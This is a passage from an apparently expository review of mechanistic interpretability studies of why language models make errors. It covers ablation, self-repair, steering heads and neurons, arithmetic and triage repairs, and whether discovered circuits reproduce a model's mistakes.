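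The results look better when measured by accuracy. Even under the most detailed hypothesis, the scrubbed model was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for always answering "unbalanced". The researchers argued that the scrubbed model was still informative but overconfident, and expected that rescaling its outputs would greatly lower the loss. That seems plausible, but the original test did not include rescaling.

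Under the first hypothesis, the scrubbed model's average loss was 1.31 on balanced strings and 0.25 on unbalanced ones, so it leaned heavily towards false negatives. Much of this happened because the hypothesis left out the first-symbol check. For a balanced string, the procedure could substitute a count head's output from `)(`, which has equal counts. But that output marks `)(` as unbalanced because of its first symbol, so it pushes the model to reject the balanced string. Adding the first-symbol check to the hypothesis halved the loss on balanced strings to 0.65.

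These are errors of the explanation, however, and the study provides very little information about the model's own errors. The researchers tested only random strings, on which the model was 99.99 percent accurate, or about ten errors in 100,000. They left out the tricky strings on which it might have failed more often. They suggested that irregularities in the first head's attention were one reason for the model's errors, but did not trace any individual error to them.

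Ablation could start from their observation that the first head gives some attention to symbols on the wrong side of its position. In a string that has many closing parentheses but ends with an opening one, this can hide the dip at the end. The dip head then fails to detect the error, but the count head detects it. If this is right, ablating the count heads should produce false positives on these strings, as well as on strings that fail only the count test.

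### Backup components and doses

The count head can compensate for the loss of the dip head because both are always active. In other cases, a component seems to compensate only after another is removed. In the best-known example, GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two people's names. When researchers ablated the heads that copy the correct name, backup heads began to copy it, and heads that normally suppress the name had a weaker effect. This response, called self-repair, makes the ablated component look less important than it is.

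Removing a component could also hide its role in an error if later components change in response. Suppose a head contributes −1.0 to a margin, a later neuron that opposes the head contributes +0.8, and everything else contributes −0.3, for a total of −0.5. Subtracting the head's contribution predicts a margin of +0.5 without it. But if removing the head also removes the neuron's +0.8, the margin is −0.3 and the answer is still wrong. A researcher who looked only at the answer would wrongly conclude that the head did not contribute to the error.

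Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is mostly opposition of this kind and that the model doesn't react to the damage at all. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged factual statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal separating the two answers. Instead of deleting these core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues varied their signal in steps, from its normal value (a dose of +1) through a neutral midpoint (0) to the value for the opposite kind of statement (−1). They then measured the contribution E of each later unit:

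E = own + γ × dose

Here γ is the unit's response to the core signal, and "own" is the part that doesn't depend on it. A unit with a negative γ, called a counterweight, supports the answer more as the core signal weakens. The units' contributions mostly followed straight lines, whereas the contribution of a backup that switched on only after a failure would stay flat and then jump. Of 81 later units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted results at doses in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

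This also explains why the replacement value matters. Suppose a neuron's output is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, so the midpoint is 2. If the neuron's average output is also 2, mean ablation gives a dose of 0. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2, which does more than remove information because it is a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement itself produces. For another pair, zero ablation could give a very different dose.

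Ahmad and colleagues used only one kind of task and only statements that the models had judged correctly, so it is an open question whether counterweights behave the same way when a model is wrong. When studying errors, it is sensible to try several replacement values and to ablate suspected backups together with the main component. It is also useful to compare zero and mean ablation, because if a component adds the same push towards "yes" on every input, zero ablation will remove the resulting false positives and mean ablation will not.

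### Why a model ranked 9.11 above 9.8

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, sometimes answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. That year, the research organisation Transluce used this error to demonstrate Monitor, a tool that labels the model's neurons by the concepts they respond to and lets a user turn groups of them up or down. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, recounts that neurons related to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses were mainly suspected of causing the error, and that turning them down reduced the error rate by 21 percent. This explanation is plausible because 11 September comes after 8 September and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8.

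The reduction is evidence that these neurons contribute to the error. Stronger evidence would require the controls described above. Turning down the same number of unrelated neurons should help less, and the model should still answer correctly when 9.11 is the larger number, as in a comparison with 9.08.

Sandoval found that the error in the instruction-trained version of the model depends on the prompt's layout. The model answered correctly when the question was followed by "Answer:" but incorrectly when the same question was laid out with "Q:" and "A:". Sandoval chose eight neurons that were more active in a failing format and tried to steer them towards their values in the working one. This never fixed the error, and only one of the eight differed meaningfully between the formats. The result is evidence against a simple repair using a few neurons, but it doesn't directly test Transluce's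 account, because Sandoval chose the neurons by format and not by concept.

Patching worked better. Copying the output of all the attention heads in layer 10 from the run with the working format into the run with the failing one corrected the answer, and copying in the other direction caused the error. Copying the whole layer produced gibberish. The two runs differed only in format, so the patch identifies a place where the format affects the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model ever answers 9.11.

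The paper's more surprising claims need better evidence. According to Sandoval, any eight of the even-numbered heads in layer 10 are enough for the repair, while no set of odd-numbered heads works. But a head's number is largely an arbitrary label, and in this model, swapping neighbouring heads along with their weights changes no output. The 1,000 successful trials used a temperature of zero, where the model should give the same answer every time, so they are close to a single observation. The paper also lists error rates such as 95 percent, even though each model was reportedly run ten times. Only two of the five pairs of decimals produced the error, and the repair worked on one of them.

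Other explanations concern how models process numbers. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, attributes the similar mistake of ranking 9.11 above 9.9 to tokenization, which leads the model to compare the last tokens, 11 and 9. This can't fully explain the error in Llama 3.1 8B, which ranked 8.7 and 8.12 correctly in both formats in Sandoval's tests, even though 12 is larger than 7.

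*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) argues that models represent numbers digit by digit instead of as quantities. When Llama 3 8B compared whole numbers below 1,000 that differed in one digit, it was right 94 percent of the time if they differed in the units, 97 percent for the tens and 92 percent for the hundreds. A model that compared quantities should be most accurate when the hundreds differ. Each number was a single token, so splitting numbers into tokens couldn't have caused the errors. But the test shows only that digits matter in general. A digit-based model could still compare 9.8 and 9.11 correctly by starting with the first decimal place.

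A model may also make the right comparison and then fail to use it. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested comparisons between numbers written in different notations. Simple classifiers could recover the right answer from the models' hidden states fairly accurately, but the models' own answers were only 50 to 70 percent correct, where chance is 50 percent.

*Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*, a blog post based on about 15 hours of research, looks for where Gemma-2-2B-IT loses the right answer to questions of the form "Is a > b?" The model had to answer yes or no. For decimals, it was always right when the correct answer was yes, but only 5 to 15 percent of the time when the correct answer was no. When a yes or no was read directly from the intermediate layers, accuracy reached 80 to 90 percent a few layers before the end, then fell close to chance for decimals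 in the last layer. Replacing the output of the last layer's neurons with the previous layer's improved the answers, as did removing 50 of the last layer's 9,216 neurons.

The post tested the removal on questions that weren't used to choose the neurons, so the improvement wasn't just a fit to the original sample. But the method ranked neurons by how strongly they pushed towards wrong answers, and nearly all the wrong answers on decimals were "yes", so it would tend to select neurons that push towards "yes" on every question. Subtracting a constant from the yes–no gap might work just as well, and comparing the two would show whether the 50 neurons do anything more specific than push the model towards "yes".

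## How errors arise inside pretrained models

Gemma-2-2B-IT seemed to have the right answer to decimal comparisons a few layers before it gave the wrong one. Another model might never work out the right answer at all. These faults look identical from outside, but they should leave different traces in the network and respond to different repairs:

| Cause of the wrong answer | What researchers should find inside | What should fix it |
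|---|---|---|
| The right computation is absent | Nothing that tracks the right answer | Further training |
| It is present but outvoted | Some components favour the right answer, but the others together favour a wrong one more strongly | Amplifying the components that are right, or removing some that are wrong |
| It is present but not consulted | The right value, in a place that the deciding components don't read | Copying the value to a place that they do read |

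Suppose a reliable head adds 1.5 to the margin and everything else subtracts 2.0, so the margin is −0.5 and the answer is wrong. Multiplying the head's output by 1.5 raises its contribution to 2.25 and the margin to +0.25, which corrects the answer. If the head contributes nothing, either because the computation is absent or because its result never reaches this decision, scaling its output cannot correct the answer.

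### Outvoted components in code completion

The best-documented case of outvoting is the task in which Rai and colleagues had seven models finish a line of code. After the comment `#print the string 454`, for example, the prompt continues with `print(str(str(454`, and the model has to choose the token `)))`. Each number of closing parentheses from one to four has its own token. All seven models were at least 99 percent accurate when the line needed one or two, but some did much worse when it needed more:

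| Model | Accuracy when three are needed | Accuracy when four are needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% |

Rai and colleagues used direct logit attribution to find each component's own score for each of the four answers. They counted a component as correct if its score was highest for the right answer. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 attention heads, 34 were correct at least 70 percent of the time on one or more of the four kinds of prompt. Only head 0 in layer 30 (L30H0) did so on all four. It was almost 100 percent accurate, while the whole model averaged 96 percent. The head attended mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis was still open.

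Of the 34 heads, 27 were accurate on only one kind of prompt. This means very little, because a head that always favours `)` is right whenever the line needs one parenthesis and wrong otherwise. L30H0 must be doing more than that, but four kinds of prompt are still a small test, because prompts of the same kind differ only in the three-digit number. A head that favoured a random answer for each kind would be right on all four once in 256 tries, so some of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads could succeed by luck. The attention pattern makes luck a less likely explanation for L30H0, but testing the head on lines with other function names would be more convincing.

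### Why few components are selective

A component can favour the right answer most and still raise the wrong answers nearly as much. To measure this, Rai and colleagues said that a component "promotes" a token if its score for that token is at least half of its highest score for any token in the vocabulary. They then calculated two rates for each component and each answer. For `)))`, these are:

- recall, the share of prompts needing `)))` on which the component promotes it;
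- precision, the share of prompts needing `)))` among those on which the component promotes it.

In each calculation, half of the prompts needed the token being tested, and the other half needed one of the other three tokens. A component that promoted `)))` on 90 of 100 prompts that need it and on 80 of 100 that don't would have a recall of 90 percent but a precision of only 90/170, or 53 percent. Promoting `)))` on every prompt would give a precision of 50 percent.

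In all seven models, most components had low recall and low precision. A few had high recall, but none had high precision. The models therefore seem to produce right answers by adding up many contributions that each favour the right token only slightly over the wrong ones, and a sum like this can easily come out wrong.

Feed-forward neurons lack selectivity partly because each one can only add positive or negative multiples of one fixed vector. For neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama, the multiplier averages −1.04 when the line needs one parenthesis, which raises the score of `)`. It averages +1.29 when the line needs four, which raises the score of `))))`. This also raises the score of `)))`, so the neuron can't promote either of those last two tokens without the other.

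The sign of a neuron's multiplier alone determines which of the four answers the neuron favours most. A neuron can therefore be correct on at most two of the four kinds of prompt, and no neuron in the seven models exceeded that. Attention heads don't have this limit, because they can write a different vector for each input.

### Amplifying the reliable heads

If reliable heads are present but other heads outweigh them, amplifying the reliable ones should help. Rai and colleagues built RASteer to do this. It ranks heads by how many kinds of prompt they handle correctly, then by a score that combines precision and recall, and multiplies the outputs of the top heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2.

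Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0 to about 100 percent on lines that needed three or four parentheses, and Llama2-7b's from 1 to about 100 percent on lines that needed four. With up to 60 heads amplified, every model reached about 100 percent on all four kinds of prompt, except that GPT-2 Small still failed on lines that needed four. Rai and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 Small failed because it had too few accurate heads or because its heads were unusually noisy, but the results supported neither explanation.

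RASteer amplifies the same heads regardless of how many closing parentheses a line needs. A constant push towards `))))` can't explain the gains, because it would have caused errors on lines that need fewer. The heads' outputs must already have contained information about how many parentheses were needed, so GPT-2 XL's score of zero was not due to a missing computation.

The evidence about what outweighed these heads is less direct. Rai and colleagues describe faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones, but RASteer does not change the faulty ones. Removing the faulty mechanisms and checking whether the errors disappear would be a better test of this claim.

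The study also doesn't compare RASteer with amplifying randomly chosen heads. Its baseline ranked heads by activation patching, which worked about as well as RASteer in models with over a billion parameters but failed in the smaller ones. In Pythia-6.9b, amplifying either four heads from RASteer's ranking or four different heads from the patching ranking raised accuracy to about 100 percent. Pythia may have several sound mechanisms, or amplifying almost any set of late heads may work. Testing random sets would distinguish these explanations. Amplification doesn't always help. In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying five heads that act at earlier positions, in addition to the ten already amplified, cut accuracy from about 100 percent to 4 percent.

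Amplifying 20 heads did little damage to the models' general coding ability. On the HumanEval test, CodeLlama's score fell from 30.5 to 29.9 percent, while Pythia's rose from 10.4 to 11.0 and Llama2's from 11.6 to 17.1. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial prompts may have exaggerated the method's benefits.

### Heads that support wrong steps in reasoning

When a model reasons step by step, one wrong token can make the later steps wrong. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, looked for the causes of such tokens in four open models. They used seven kinds of problem, such as multiplying numbers or keeping track of actions in a story, that can be made longer without requiring new skills. Accuracy fell as the problems got longer, mostly because one or two kinds of mistake became more common. In stories with 50 actions, 78.6 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's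 errors came from recalling the wrong name.

At the positions where these mistakes occur, Li and colleagues zeroed each attention head in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's own answer changed. A few heads in early layers were essential to both right and wrong answers. Otherwise, almost entirely different heads supported right and wrong answers.

Both groups fed into many of the same later heads, which wrote the answer into the residual stream. Six of the ten most important answer-writing heads were the same for right and wrong answers. Even when the model chose the wrong token, two of these heads still had the right one among their top candidates, with an average rank of 4.3, against 2.5 for the wrong one. This pattern would be expected if the right token were outvoted.

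Removing any one of four heads that supported wrong answers raised the probability of the right token by about 0.6 on average. The effect persisted on a fresh sample of errors, and most answers that had been right stayed right. Li and colleagues then repeated the search for supporting heads on the corrected answers. Fourteen of the top 15 were heads that also supported ordinary right answers, so the removal seems to have let the model reach the right answer through its usual computation.

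The role of the removed heads is less clear. Three of the four are in the first layer, where a head can only combine the vectors of the tokens themselves. Such a head probably passes on information about the text that causes errors in later layers, since it can't work through a mistaken line of reasoning itself.

Li and colleagues used the finding to build a method that runs while the model is writing. Whenever the model is unusually uncertain about a token, a small trained model selects which heads to remove. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 41.7 to 48.5 percent, and removing randomly chosen heads did worse. When the researchers gave the method the exact locations of the errors, accuracy reached 61.3 percent. Knowing when to intervene was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but the model still got many problems wrong.

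### When the computation may be absent

RASteer raised Pythia-6.9b's accuracy on multiplication from 14.4 to 34.7 percent, but it left GPT-2 XL at zero on addition and subtraction. GPT-2 XL had also scored zero on the longer lines of code, but amplifying a few attention heads was enough to fix that. A natural explanation is that GPT-2 XL contains a working method for parentheses but not for addition or subtraction.

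LLaMA3-8B is a similar case. It got none of Li and colleagues' multiplication problems right, even when their method was given the locations of the errors. The same information raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on this task from 43.0 to 58.3 percent.

Neither failure proves that the computation is absent. In the arithmetic test, RASteer amplified only 30 heads, chosen for their direct contributions to the answer, and the right value might have been elsewhere in the model. On long problems, a model can score zero even if it gets most steps right. If it gets each of 50 steps right 90 percent of the time, independently, it will complete only about 0.5 percent of problems without an error.

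Training classifiers to read the right answer from every layer would give stronger evidence about whether it is absent. If they failed on the hard problems but succeeded on easier ones in the same model, the answer's absence would explain the failures better than a faulty search method would. Even then, the answer might be present in a form that simple classifiers can't read.

### Weak support from many arithmetic rules

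A computation can also be partly present. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four pretrained models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found neurons in the middle and late layers that each respond to a simple numerical pattern, but no sign of a general procedure like column subtraction. One neuron in Llama3-8B becomes active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to properties such as an even first number. No single neuron picks out the correct answer, 158, but together they can give it the highest score.

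Ablation supports this account. For each pattern, Nikankin and colleagues zeroed all the neurons that responded to it. Accuracy on prompts that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 percent, and fell less on other prompts. The remaining accuracy is expected if each answer depends on several patterns.

One study compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong matched the patterns of more neurons on average, so a shortage of matching neurons does not seem to explain the errors. However, the matching neurons added slightly less in total to the logit of the right answer than they did on the prompts it answered correctly. Some may not have become active when they should have, and others may have raised that logit too little.

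This is only modest evidence about the errors, because the difference was small and concerns only what the neurons add to the right answer. The margin also depends on what they add to the strongest wrong answer. Measuring both would show whether the right answer had unusually weak support or a wrong one had unusually strong support.

The account may also explain why RASteer raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on addition only from 82.3 to 84.3 percent. Nikankin and colleagues found that a few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the final position, where neurons compute the answer. Amplifying heads would then strengthen the neurons' inputs without improving the rules the neurons apply.

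### Checking a sum without consulting the answer

A model can also calculate the right answer and not use it. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four small models to judge short solutions to word problems. A correct solution might say that 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 13 apples. They inserted a wrong number into the equation, the final answer or both. When both have the same wrong number, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", the solution is consistent but wrong.

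They gave the models pairs of solutions, one correct and one wrong, and counted a pair as right only if the model judged both correctly:

| Model | Pairs right when only the equation is wrong | Pairs right when both numbers are wrong but agree |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 41.0% |

All four models could do the sums. When they had to complete the equations themselves, they were right every time.

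A solution is valid only if its equation is correct and its final answer matches the equation's result. If "valid" is the positive answer, accepting a solution with a wrong equation and a matching final answer is a false positive. The models seem to check mainly whether the numbers match, much as a faulty parentheses model might check only the final depth.

Bertolazzi and colleagues found attention heads, which they call consistency heads, that could carry out this check. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one head in layer 12 attends strongly from each digit of the final answer to the corresponding digit in the equation, but only when the two digits are the same. All the results were between 10 and 19, so the first digits always matched and only the second digits could differ.

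The order of the layers explains why the models don't use the correct sum. Consistency heads are in the lower and middle layers, and a head can read only what earlier layers have written. In Qwen, simple classifiers could read the correct sum from the residual stream only in much later layers, after the check had happened. In Phi-3-Mini, they could read it fairly well in the middle layers, and Phi-3-Mini also caught more consistent errors than the other models. We would expect this if the explanation is right, though one model isn't much evidence.

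In one intervention, Bertolazzi and colleagues supplied the missing value. Qwen processes numbers one digit at a time, so at the 1 in "5 + 8 = 16", its late layers have already computed that the next digit should be 3. The researchers added the residual stream from layer 22 at that position to layer 1 at the next position, which held the wrong digit 6. Accuracy on consistent errors rose by about 81 percentage points and did not fall markedly on solutions where only the equation was wrong. Similar transfers also significantly improved Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini.

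In another intervention, the researchers gave six consistency heads the attention patterns from a solution whose numbers disagreed, multiplied by 3.1, and used six randomly chosen heads as a control. This also made Qwen better at rejecting consistent errors. The edit works by making matching numbers look different, so it shows that the heads influence the verdict but not that the model has started to check the sum. The same edit would probably make Qwen reject correct solutions too.

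### What a successful repair can confirm

Both interventions made Qwen reject more wrong solutions, but only adding the value from layer 22 tested whether the sum had been available but unused. A successful repair is stronger evidence for a diagnosis when the repair would have been unlikely to work if the diagnosis were wrong. Suppose a repair has a 90 percent chance of working if the diagnosis is right and a 60 percent chance if it is wrong. Its success then multiplies the odds in favour of the diagnosis by 90/60, or 1.5. If the repair has only a 10 percent chance of working when the diagnosis is wrong, its success multiplies the odds by nine.

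Changing the consistency heads is a weak test by this standard, since almost any strong signal that the numbers disagree should produce the verdict "invalid". Supplying the sum is a stronger test, because it probably wouldn't work if the model had no correct sum, or had already used the sum and ignored it. An even better test would add the late-layer state from a problem whose answer is 16. If the model compares the added value with the written one, it should now accept 5 + 8 = 16 and reject 5 + 8 = 13, and a general push towards "invalid" couldn't produce both results.

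RASteer's success is strong evidence that the model does not lack the necessary computation, but it is weaker evidence for Rai and colleagues' account of the faulty components. Amplifying the correct signal enough would fix the answer whether the competing signal came from many noisy components or from one strong one.

A repair may fail because the diagnosis is wrong, but the intervention may also have been too weak, acted in the wrong place or never taken effect. Sometimes the output treated as an error was actually correct.

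### Missed emergencies in clinical triage

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report that attempts to repair two language models' errors mostly failed. They gave the models 400 patient cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. Doctors had judged 144 of the cases hazardous and 256 benign. Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, detected 51 of the hazards, or 35 percent. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65, or 45 percent.

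Yet a simple classifier trained on Qwen's hidden states separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues concluded that the model knew about the hazards but didn't act on what it knew. They then tried four ways of using the models' internals to correct the missed hazards:

- For Steerling, they changed the values of 20 concepts associated with hazards.
- For Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, and fixed the values of 20 features associated with hazards.
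- They also took the average difference between Qwen's hidden states on detected and missed hazards in layer 22, and added it to the residual stream while the model was answering.
- They did nearly the same thing in layer 23, with a vector that they call a truthfulness separator.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
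| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22 vector, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22 vector, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23 vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23 vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

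The Steerling figures cover only the 200 cases that a doctor wrote for the study. Steerling's best result for hazard concepts came from switching them off, which should have made hazards harder to detect, and changing random concepts worked about as well. The corrections therefore probably came from disrupting the model in general. Almost all of Steerling's concept values were already close to zero, so the model may send most of its information by other routes.

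The strongest vector in layer 23 had a clearer effect, correcting 19 missed hazards but making Qwen miss 4 it had detected. No random vector was tested at that strength, but at strength 5 a random vector corrected 3 misses and caused 9 new ones. These results cover only the hazardous cases. If the layer 23 vector also made Qwen report hazards in many of the 256 benign cases, it merely lowered the threshold for reporting one.

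When Basu and colleagues changed the autoencoder features, none of the model's outputs changed, even when they doubled the values or used random features. They suggest that later layers compensated, which is possible. But an imperfect reconstruction of the residual stream would normally alter at least a few words, so the edit may never have reached the model.

The main problem is that the diagnosis is uncertain. A program scored Qwen as having detected a hazard if its answer contained a phrase such as "call your doctor", so it missed equivalent advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better version of the program, Qwen's measured detection rate rose from 45 to 73 percent, and missed hazards fell from 79 to 39. About half of the errors that the interventions were supposed to correct were therefore scoring errors. Basu and colleagues note that they scored answers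 the same way with and without steering, but steering can't correct an answer that was already right, and a change of wording alone could count as a correction.

The classifier's high score doesn't establish that Qwen recognised the hazards either. The score was already 0.96 in layer 0, before most of the model's processing, so much of it may come from the wording of the cases. A doctor wrote half of the cases, which contained 132 of the 144 hazards, and the other half were real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell the two sources apart would have an AUC of about 0.83. Some of the remaining signal may be medical knowledge, but the experiment doesn't show how much, or whether Qwen uses it when writing an answer.

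The successful repairs had much easier targets. In the parentheses task, the answer was one of four tokens, and the amplified heads already favoured the right one. In the arithmetic task, Bertolazzi and colleagues knew which digit was missing, where the model had computed it and where the check took place. In the triage task, answers ran to as many as 300 tokens and covered dangers as different as allergic reactions and missed prescriptions. An average difference between detected and missed cases may partly reflect which kinds of danger the model detects, and adding it to every case won't necessarily supply what a particular answer lacks.

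To test whether Qwen fails to use information it contains, researchers could first rescore its answers by hand and train the classifier on cases from a single source. If the classifier still outperformed Qwen's answers, they could create pairs of cases that differ only in one detail, such as a drug dose, that makes one of them dangerous. Patching between the two versions would then show where information about that detail stops influencing the answer.

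## Whether explanations of correct answers also explain wrong ones

The research on missed arithmetic mistakes and missed emergencies started from wrong answers. Most mechanistic studies instead start from a task that a model does well and look for a circuit, a sub-network meant to explain how the model does the task. If a circuit captures how the model chooses its answers, it should also make the same mistakes as the model. Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested this in 2026 and found that most circuits don't.

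### Finding and scoring a circuit

Researchers treat the model as a graph when they search for a circuit. Each attention head and each layer of feed-forward neurons is a node, and an edge connects it to every later node that takes its output as input. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small.

The basic search applies activation patching to one edge at a time, using matched pairs of prompts, and keeps the edge if the output changes enough. ACDC, an algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), automates this search by working backwards from the output and removing each edge that makes little difference.

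Testing thousands of edges one by one is slow, so a faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates each edge's effect instead. It multiplies the change in the edge's value by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in that value. The estimate fails if the gradient is near zero where it is measured, so Hanna and colleagues' version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

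To score a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and compare the result with the intact model. The usual score is faithfulness, and a common version uses average margins:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (model − empty)

"Model" is the intact model's average margin, "circuit" is the average with everything outside the circuit ablated, and "empty" is the average with every component ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit's average margin equals the model's.

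An average like this can hide the fact that a circuit reproduces none of the model's errors. Suppose a model answers 990 prompts correctly with a margin of 3.6 and 10 incorrectly with a margin of −0.5, for an average of 3.56. A circuit with a margin of 3.5 on the first group and +0.5 on the second averages 3.47. If the empty circuit's average is zero, the faithfulness is 0.975, even though the circuit correctly answers all ten prompts that the model gets wrong.

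### The name-prediction circuit

The best-known circuit is in GPT-2 Small and predicts which of two people receives something. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct answer is Mary, the recipient, and the plausible wrong answer is John, the subject. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that the model gave a higher probability to the recipient's name than to the subject's on 99.3 percent of 100,000 generated prompts.

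Their circuit has 26 attention heads. To follow how they interact, it helps to know how a head decides where to attend. It computes a vector called a query at its own position and compares it with another vector, a key, at each position it can draw on. Positions whose keys match the query best get the most weight. The main groups of heads are:

- duplicate-token heads, which act at the second "John" and register that the name has occurred before;
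- subject-inhibition heads, which pass this information to the end of the sentence and change the name movers' queries so that they attend less to John;
- name-mover heads, which attend to the remaining name, Mary, and raise its logit;
- negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to.

The circuit also includes the backup heads involved in self-repair. Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative name movers may limit the model's loss when it makes mistakes by making it less confident.

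When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, it kept 87 percent of the model's average margin of 3.56. They also tested whether the circuit was complete. If it includes everything relevant, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should affect both equally. This held for most sets of heads, but a targeted search found sets whose removal made the two margins differ by as much as 3.09, so the model was using something outside the circuit.

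A circuit can even outperform the full model when the rest of the model is ablated. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added a sentence to the prompts that repeats the recipient's name, such as "Mary was happy". On these prompts, the model's average margin was 2.12 and the circuit's was 2.72. When the recipient's name appeared three times, the margins were 1.23 and 3.17. Their simpler measure of faithfulness, which divides the circuit's margin by the model's, was 2.59 in that case.

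The extra mentions of Mary interfere with the model because both names now count as repeated. Testing the circuit removes this misleading information, because ablation cuts the paths that would carry Mary's repetition to the duplicate-token heads. These heads then respond only to John's repetition.

### Disagreements on individual prompts

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the name-prediction circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The average score is lower when researchers divide the circuit's average margin by the model's than when they calculate the ratio for each prompt and then average the ratios. Some single-prompt ratios reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's margin is close to zero. Changing the ablation method could move the circuit's score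 below 0 or above 100 percent.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which a circuit does worst. They measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's output probabilities, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ. In their stricter comparison, the replacement activations came from prompts with different names but the same object and place. Over a million pairs of prompts, the name-prediction circuit had an average divergence of 0.59 and a maximum of 8.83.

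The prompts on which the circuit did worst looked ordinary. In one, Alicia and Steven are having fun at a hospital, and the last sentence begins "Steven gave a kiss to". The model correctly favored Alicia as the next word, but the circuit strongly favored Steven. The circuit did especially badly on prompts about a kiss or a necklace, although its supposed method ignores the object being given. A circuit for completing Python documentation also failed on some ordinary inputs. A third circuit, which completes a range of years with a later year, gave an acceptable answer even in its ten worst cases.

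In these examples, the circuit makes a mistake that the model doesn't. Zhang and colleagues extended this work by examining how often a circuit fails to reproduce the model's mistakes.

### Measuring agreement on errors

Zhang and colleagues divide the prompts by whether the intact model answers correctly, then compare the circuit's answers with the model's in each group:

- correct agreement is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives;
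- error agreement is the share of the model's wrong answers for which the circuit gives the same wrong answer;
- the gap is correct agreement minus error agreement.

Different wrong answers from the circuit and the model count as a disagreement. When only two answers are possible, as in the name task, a circuit that gives a different answer from the model on an error must give the correct one.

GPT-2 Small made 884 errors on 100,000 new name prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested the circuits on all of these errors and on 10,000 prompts that the model had answered correctly. Besides the published manual circuit, they tested circuits from ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, a method that learns which edges to keep by gradient descent. These are the results with mean ablation:

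| Circuit | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 84.3 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 85.5 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 57.4 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 86.9 |

Choosing between the names by coin flip would give an error agreement of 50 percent. All four circuits score lower, so they systematically correct the model's errors. Overall agreement does not reveal this problem. The manual circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8 percent of all prompts, but a program that always gave the right name would agree on 99.1 percent and reproduce none of the errors.

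The three automated methods selected circuits to match the model's output probabilities, whether or not the model was right. But the model erred on fewer than one in 90 of the prompts used to find the circuits, so failing to reproduce those errors had little effect on the overall match.

Changing the ablation method helped only partly. With resample ablation, the manual circuit's error agreement rose to 40.6 percent, while its correct agreement fell to 91.2 percent. Some of that increase could be noise, because random disturbances bring both kinds of agreement closer to 50 percent. EAP-IG did better, with 51.4 percent error agreement and 97.8 percent correct agreement, but it still failed to reproduce almost half of the errors.

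### When errors are common

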